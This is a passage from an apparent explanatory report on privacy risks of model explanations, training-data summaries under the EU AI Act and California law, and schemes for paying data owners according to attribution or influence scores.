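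Unusual records, like those of the four children in Koh and Liang's hospital example, tend to be more exposed because each has more influence on the model. But the figures for small groups are uncertain. Children up to ten made up less than 0.1% of the records, at most a few in each sample, and only 15 photographs had birds. The differences between ethnic groups were mostly small, and Shokri and colleagues call their findings on minorities preliminary.

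Someone who can request many explanations may learn much more. A later version of the paper, *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, reports recovering almost the entire training set when each record had many features. Random requests were less effective because the same few unusual records kept appearing. Methods such as RelatIF, which reduce this repetition to make explanations more useful, could therefore expose more people.

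Feature attributions can also reveal who was in the training data, even though they don't display anyone's record. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, describes how the size and spread of the feature scores can differ depending on whether a person's record was used in training. Influence-based explanations are riskier because they work by showing training records.

### Describing the dataset instead of one answer

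A description of the whole dataset can inform the public without showing individual records. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025, specifies what the summary must contain. The Commission's website lists no later version.

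Developers must name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources. If they collected text from the web themselves, they must list the top 10% of website domains by the amount of content taken from each. They don't have to identify individual works or give the proportions of different sources. They can report the amount of text as one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo fall into the same range as a dataset one thousandth the size.

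The summary and an influence-based explanation answer mostly different questions:

| Question | Influence-based explanation | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Which texts affected this answer? | Gives an estimate | Doesn't say |
| Did the developer use my website? | Shows it only if a page ranks high | Shows it if the domain is in the top 10% |
| Did the developer use my article? | Shows it only if the article ranks high | Doesn't have to say |
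| Did the developer train on users' conversations with its chatbot? | Can't rule it out | Says yes or no |

For websites outside the top 10%, the Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they used the site, but this is voluntary. Smaller companies have to list fewer domains.

The obligation has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Office can enforce it from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Few developers had complied by 12 January 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found only five published summaries by then, none from a major provider.

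California has required a similar "high-level summary" since January 2026. Orr reports that OpenAI's disclosure lists only broad categories, such as public internet sources, licensed datasets and user data, so copyright holders can't tell from it whether OpenAI used their work. The AI company xAI challenged the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI was appealing in October.

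Orr doubts that more detailed lists would be enough to hold companies to account, because a list of contents doesn't show why a developer chose those sources or how anyone could contest the choice. An influence score wouldn't show this either, since it estimates how the chosen data affected the model.

### Paying data owners by influence

Some researchers hope to use attribution to pay the people whose work trained a model. Wührl and colleagues distinguish three possible grounds for credit: the output resembles the work, the work influenced the model, or the developer used the work at all. Payment based on influence could reward a writer whose work helped shape an answer that doesn't resemble it.

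Paying people by influence is difficult because a work's influence depends on what else is in the data. If the owners of the two near-identical farm loans in the earlier example each received a dollar per unit of leave-one-out effect, they would get $7.20 in total, although the loans' joint effect would be worth $48 at that rate. A competitor could also reduce a writer's payment by adding copies of the writer's work to the training data. Wührl and colleagues likewise note that a second fiction dataset may be worth less to a developer who already has one.

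*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely considered people who manipulate attribution scores, although companies may use such scores to price data. Wührl and colleagues suggest that payment systems based on similarity should credit the oldest source when several match an output, so that nobody profits from copying.

A hypothetical service for fiction writers would pay them a share of a licence fee whenever a developer trains on their work. It would also pay them a small amount when the AI suggests something very similar to a rare element of their writing, and a larger amount if the user adopts the suggestion. The scheme does not use influence scores. Writers and users can judge a resemblance for themselves, but they can't do this with an influence score.

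The AI company ProRata avoids having to trace training data because its system looks up articles while answering a question and can credit the ones it retrieves. ProRata offers to share half of its revenue with publishers and has a deal with an organisation representing nearly all of the Danish news industry. *ANML* (2026) instead proposes paying contributors in proportion to the weight their data get during training. This rewards data that the training system rates as high quality, whether or not they affect a particular answer.

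If payments followed influence scores, who gets paid could depend on the attribution method, because different methods can produce almost unrelated rankings. If the training data were closed, the company that owes the money would choose the method, and the data owners could not check the result.
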